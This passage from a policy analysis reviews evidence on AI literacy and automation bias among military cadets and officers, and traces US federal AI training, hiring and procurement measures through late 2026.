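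Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. The table shows the main results.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI Background Index | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
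| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds in which the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Algorithm aversion, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two sets of figures for wrong advice differ mainly because they have different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. The adjusted figures come from a regression that covers only the 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong and controls for age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI. About half of all advice was wrong, so excluding the rounds with correct advice roughly doubles the rates. By either measure, the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public.

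The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted a participant as averse if the AI was right and the participant did not switch to match its advice. But the counts appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer, so there was nothing to reject. The 702 members of the public played 3,510 easy rounds and got AI advice in about 45 percent of them, or roughly 1,580. The table lists 1,592 rounds, too many for the researchers to have excluded those where the AI agreed. The near-identical rates may therefore be weak evidence of whether cadets and civilians were equally reluctant to take good advice.

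That reluctance can be as deadly as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the crew overrode a correct identification from the ship's combat system.

### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets showed less automation bias because of their education, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI, and it made "The Human and the Machine" its academic theme for 2024–25. The cadets' behaviour also fits this explanation. They switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public. They were more likely than the public to find AI exciting, but also more likely to think it dangerous and less likely to think it more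 accurate than humans.

The regression casts doubt on whether knowledge of AI made the difference. Once it controlled for who was a cadet, a person's AI Background Index did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Something about being at West Point mattered, but the index, the study's only measure of AI knowledge and experience, did not capture it. The earlier curve does not explain the result either. The cadets' average score of 0.41 is close to the old turning point of 0.42, where reliance on AI should have been highest. The scores are not strictly comparable, however, because for the new study Kahn and colleagues weighted the index's three parts equally and counted technical degrees as experience.

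Other differences between the groups could account for the gap:

- **Skill at the task.** The cadets did far better in practice, while the public was close to guessing. People who can identify the aircraft themselves have less reason to defer to an adviser. The regression took account of practice scores and found that they did not predict errors, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.
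- **Timing.** The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the task had not changed and the average person still knew little about AI. Yet they attribute part of the cadets' higher index scores to greater exposure to AI since 2022.
- **Selection.** West Point chooses its students, and the cadets were mostly men and more likely to study technical subjects. They were also training for the American military, while the public came from nine countries.
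- **Other military training.** Cadets learn to make decisions under pressure, which might make them slower to abandon a correct answer whatever they know about AI.

The result gives the essay's argument some support, because future officers at an institution that takes AI education seriously resisted bad advice better. But it reflects a whole military education lasting years, so it isn't evidence about short courses. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). The cadets were also not senior officials deciding which systems to buy.

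### Senior officers, and the appeal of AI to people who know less

Paul Lushenko, a professor at the US Army War College, studied people closer to those the essay was about. In October 2023 he surveyed senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the military will draw its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine scenarios about a major war in which the Army used a new AI technology (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). He randomly varied nine features, including the technology's accuracy, how much control humans had over it and how many civilians died, and asked the officers how much they trusted the technology.

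On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most accurate systems and 0.59 for the least accurate. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with humans and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones, and it fell to 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest. International regulation also increased trust. These officers did not want to hand decisions over to machines, and their trust depended on features that ought to matter. But Lushenko told them how accurate each system was and measured their stated trust in it. He did not test their knowledge of AI or whether they would notice a system's mistakes, and real systems do not always come with a reliable accuracy figure. The sample was also small. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko put it at nearly 100 officers and said it did not represent the military as a whole.

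He later put the same questions to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Young officers in general may therefore not share the West Point cadets' caution.

If education makes people more careful with AI, it may also make them less eager to use it. Across seven studies, Tully and colleagues found that people with lower AI literacy were usually more receptive to AI. Most of these studies measured literacy using tests with right and wrong answers, unlike the surveys of officials. In one, undergraduates with lower scores were more willing to have AI write their assignments. In another, of 1,000 people, less literate participants rated AI as less capable and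 feared it more, but were also more likely to see it as magical and feel awe at it. Tully and colleagues argue that this sense of magic explains AI's appeal, and that demystifying AI could reduce that appeal. The American Marketing Association noted in its summary of the research, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), that promoting AI as magic may lead consumers to overestimate what it can do.

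This is a problem for the Pentagon's 2020 education strategy, which counted on trained leaders to create demand for AI. A course that explains how the technology works could reduce that demand. Horowitz and Kahn wanted adoption to be safe as well as quick, so they might accept some loss of enthusiasm.

The loss may also depend on the task. Tully and colleagues found that more literate participants were less willing to use AI for tasks that seem to require human qualities, such as humour or empathy, but more willing to use it for other tasks. Their participants were consumers and students, but if officials respond in the same way, a literate commander might be more willing than a novice to let AI forecast demand for spare parts and less willing to let it judge an adversary's intentions.

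## AI training and expertise in the US government since 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, including its instruction that agencies train their employees, managers and leaders. The AI Training Act stayed in force because a president cannot revoke a statute, so procurement and programme staff were still supposed to receive AI training. Much of what the order had set up also survived. The White House budget office kept the chief AI officers, the purchasing reforms and the public inventories of how agencies use AI, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which draws on agency records and interviews with federal technologists.

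The hiring drive that the order started fared worse. The Biden administration expected it to bring in about 250 people by summer 2024 and planned to hire 500 more in the year to September 2025. When the new administration began cutting staff in early 2025, many of the recruits were still on probation, which can last up to three years and makes employees easier to dismiss. Brookings could not establish how many left. Since the start of 2025, the government has posted 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise, compared with 318 AI listings in 2024 alone.

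The Pentagon lost nearly 93,000 civilian employees between December 2024 and March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *5 NDAA proposals that could impact DoD employees* (2026). That total covers every occupation, so it does not measure the loss of AI talent. The department would have had trouble measuring that loss, because auditors found in 2023 that it could not fully identify its AI workforce.

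In April 2025 the budget office told agencies to train the people who operate "high-impact" AI systems to interpret the output and act on it. In July, in its AI Action Plan, the White House told agencies to give every employee whose work could benefit from a leading language model access to one, with appropriate training, as far as practicable. Neither the April rule nor the plan set a target for how many people to train. The April rule relates to the essay's concern with automation bias because it covers people who must decide what to do with a system's recommendation. But it covers only operators, so a senior official who approves a system without ever using it could miss the training.

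In December 2025 the administration returned to recruitment with the US Tech Force, which initially aimed to bring about 1,000 technologists, many of them from industry, into government for two years. In June 2026 the president issued an executive order directing the Office of Personnel Management to expand the programme's cybersecurity hiring, and a memorandum requiring a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government could call on in a crisis. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed a similar reserve in 2021.

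These schemes add AI talent only temporarily. Brookings considers fixed-term schemes useful but argues that they depend on permanent technologists, who know how an agency buys things and remain when each cohort leaves. It also warns about conflicts of interest when people move directly from a company into government and back.

### AI tools for ordinary staff

While the number of specialists fell, access to AI spread quickly. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, began signing deals that made chatbots almost free. OpenAI charged each agency $1 for a year of ChatGPT, and Anthropic offered Claude for the same price. OpenAI reached another government-wide deal in September 2026.

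The Pentagon opened a portal, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the arrival of the two competitors on 31 August 2026. The department approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

The Office of Personnel Management has reported that over 70 percent of its staff use language models. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in their inventories, up from 710 in 2023. Some of that growth reflects clearer reporting rules. Nearly 60 percent of the uses with known status were still pilots or had not yet started. These figures exclude the Pentagon, which does not have to file an inventory.

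None of these numbers measures AI literacy. An employee may use a chatbot every day to shorten emails without learning when it is likely to invent a fact, and Tully and colleagues found in experiments that people who knew less about AI tended to use it more. Regular use can teach people something, particularly if they ask about subjects they know well and catch the mistakes. But judging whether a contractor has tested a targeting system properly takes far more knowledge than drafting emails with a chatbot.

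The inventories contain a better example of what officials need to understand. Under the 2025 rules, agencies must report extra safeguards for "high-impact" systems, those whose output is the "principal basis" for a decision with serious consequences. Two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security interpreted this differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement classed systems as not high-impact if their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection classed such systems as high-impact, while noting that its staff did not act on the output alone.

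Automation bias partly determines which reading is right. If officers are free to overrule a program but almost never do, its output is in practice the basis for their decisions, however the inventory classifies it. The official who fills in the form has to know this, and ought to check how often the officers disagree with the program. Between 2024 and 2025 agencies moved 32 systems out of the stricter category, including nine that the Department of Justice uses for law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agencies' stated reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Some of those judgements may well be correct, but the inventories do not show whether anyone checked what the staff actually did.

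Agencies also failed to report some of the required information about reducing risk for more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use in 2025. Officials may have left these gaps because they did not understand the risks, but they may also have understood them and lacked the time or expected nobody to check.

### New training requirements, and whom they reach

In December 2026 the Pentagon was working on the kind of baseline course that the commission had recommended in early 2020. Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* that the training would be required. Rebecca Morgan, who directs the academy of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, said it would be "very basic". Graham also reported that the Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board was drawing up the requirements.

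Other measures are for particular professions. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that AI would become a compulsory part of training for all the department's cybersecurity jobs. Mark Gorak, the official in charge, said he was 24,000 people short in a cyber workforce of about 240,000. He also wants to choose recruits through realistic, timed tasks done with AI's help, and to give less weight to degrees and experience. Such a test could show whether a candidate notices when the AI is wrong, provided it includes some tasks on which the AI fails.

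The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and makes maps for the military, is building AI and data management into its core job expectations. *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline* (Novelly, 2026) describes how the agency is changing its training for new and existing employees. Its analysts are a good group to start with because they will probably have to check a program's interpretation of a photograph.

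In the original draft of the House's defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027, section 833 would require the Pentagon's civilian acquisition workforce, the people who buy its equipment and services, to stay proficient in digital and AI literacy. Section 834 would require people in critical acquisition jobs to demonstrate their proficiency, and would not let the department accept a completed course or a certificate as sufficient proof. It is the only measure covered here that would require evidence of what an official can do. That would be a real change from the Pentagon's 2020 education strategy, which relied heavily on counting enrolments and completions.

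In *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that the Pentagon would define AI literacy itself and enforce its own definition, so a lenient department could satisfy both sections with an easy test. ARI also objects that the two sections improve the skills of the people who buy AI but do nothing for the technical workforce that builds it. Horowitz and Kahn would presumably see the focus on buyers as a strength, since generalists who buy AI are among the people they wanted to educate.

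In the version of the House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that the committee reported on 15 June, section 833 became section 853 and its companion became section 854, both with the same titles as before. Section 833 is now an unrelated provision on prototype contracts. The House passed the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

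The literacy requirement was not yet law in early December. The Senate had its own bill, S. 4784, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* cites as the authority for a military pay rise. On 8 December, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* still listed only House texts. The two chambers have to agree on one version, and they could drop the requirement from it.

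Few of these measures reach the generals, political appointees and congressional staff who most worried Horowitz and Kahn. The compulsory course might, if the department makes everyone take it, but a very basic course would not prepare a senior leader to decide how far to trust a system in combat. Section 854 comes closest, because it would cover people in critical acquisition jobs, including those who run large programmes. It would not cover the commanders who use what those people buy, or anyone in the White House, the State Department or Congress. Brookings recommends that senior leaders gain a solid understanding of AI's capabilities, limitations and trade-offs, and that agencies set aside time for learning and reward it in annual appraisals. Without that time and reward, it notes, busy staff have little reason to take the training that the General Services Administration already offers.

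### Other explanations for slow or poor adoption

Brookings names four main bottlenecks to federal use of AI: too few skilled people, a culture that avoids risk, procurement and funding rules, and low public trust. It includes ignorance among leaders in the culture problem. The study does not estimate how much each bottleneck matters, and it is only indirect evidence about the officials in the essay because it leaves out most national security uses.

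The best-documented problem is the shortage of skilled people. Since 2016 the government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs, and just under 3 percent of the listings mentioned AI. Agencies make up the difference with contractors, who worked on 72 percent of the systems in use whose developer is listed in the inventories. This reliance strengthens Horowitz and Kahn's case, since somebody inside the agency has to judge the contractor's work, though an informed generalist can do only part of that alone.

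In 2022 the Pentagon gave one office the job of overseeing the responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a Government Accountability Office audit that found the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Generals who have learned to ask hard questions about an AI system still need staff who can answer them, and training more generals would only increase the number of questions waiting for an answer.

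Brookings bases its account of culture mainly on interviews with current and former technologists in eight agencies. Several who had turned a pilot into a working system said it mattered that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. Some senior officials did not understand the technology or had no time to learn about it, while others were interested but had no money to spare. The essay's diagnosis fits the first group, but a course would not help those who lacked money. Technologists may also notice a manager's ignorance more readily than a manager's good reasons for saying no, so their accounts probably make literacy look somewhat more important than it is.

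The administration has openly linked AI to cuts in the federal workforce, and Brookings suggests that this may also make employees less willing to adopt it. Even employees who understand AI well may be reluctant if they expect a successful pilot to eliminate their colleagues' jobs.

Procurement and funding problems are the most direct alternative to the literacy explanation, because the delays they cause would remain even if every official were well informed. Agencies start preparing their budgets a year and a half before the money becomes available, so they must predict what AI will be able to do by then. If they want to survey the public about a system, they may need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which can take six to nine months. A security authorisation covers a system as it was when assessed, so a major update can trigger another review. The commission described similar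 delays in 2019, and they are consistent with the research on bureaucratic politics that Horowitz and Kahn themselves cited.

Radha Plumb, who led the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until January 2025, described later that year how slowly the department was adopting AI. Her office had taught the senior leaders' courses. If adoption was slow even with people like her in charge of it, senior officials' lack of understanding can't have been the only obstacle there either.

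The evidence that public distrust has slowed federal use of AI is weaker. About half of Americans say they are more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 percent four years earlier. But federal agencies reported five times as many uses of AI in 2025 as in 2023, so public concern has not obviously slowed them, and Brookings does not identify a project stopped by it. Distrust could matter more after a visible failure. Brookings notes that one such scandal in the Netherlands contributed to the fall of a government. Preventing such failures is one of the main purposes of AI literacy, so the two explanations support each other here.

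Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more concerned with the harm from delay. In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), it argues that a government which falls far behind the private sector will be unable to respond to dangers from AI or oversee the companies that build it, and may then adopt AI in a rush during a crisis. Because hasty adoption could also be unsafe, it favours steps that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff and simplifying procurement. Horowitz and Kahn had much the same aims, but the two differ on timing. Educating a generation of officials takes years, and if Forethought is right about the pace of AI, the government may have to make its most important decisions with the officials it already has.

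The America First Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to the Trump administration, has called for units of experts with a mandate to act. Such units are the clearest alternative to educating everyone, and they would give experts the authority that New York City's task force lacked. But a mandate alone is not enough, as the seven empty posts in the Pentagon's oversight office show. The essay's original objection that specialists cannot be everywhere also applies to these units.

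By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would set up evaluations of the most advanced AI models and let the government block dangerous ones, though none was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Any of them would require AI talent to run the evaluations and AI-literate officials to decide, based on the results, whether to stop a release.
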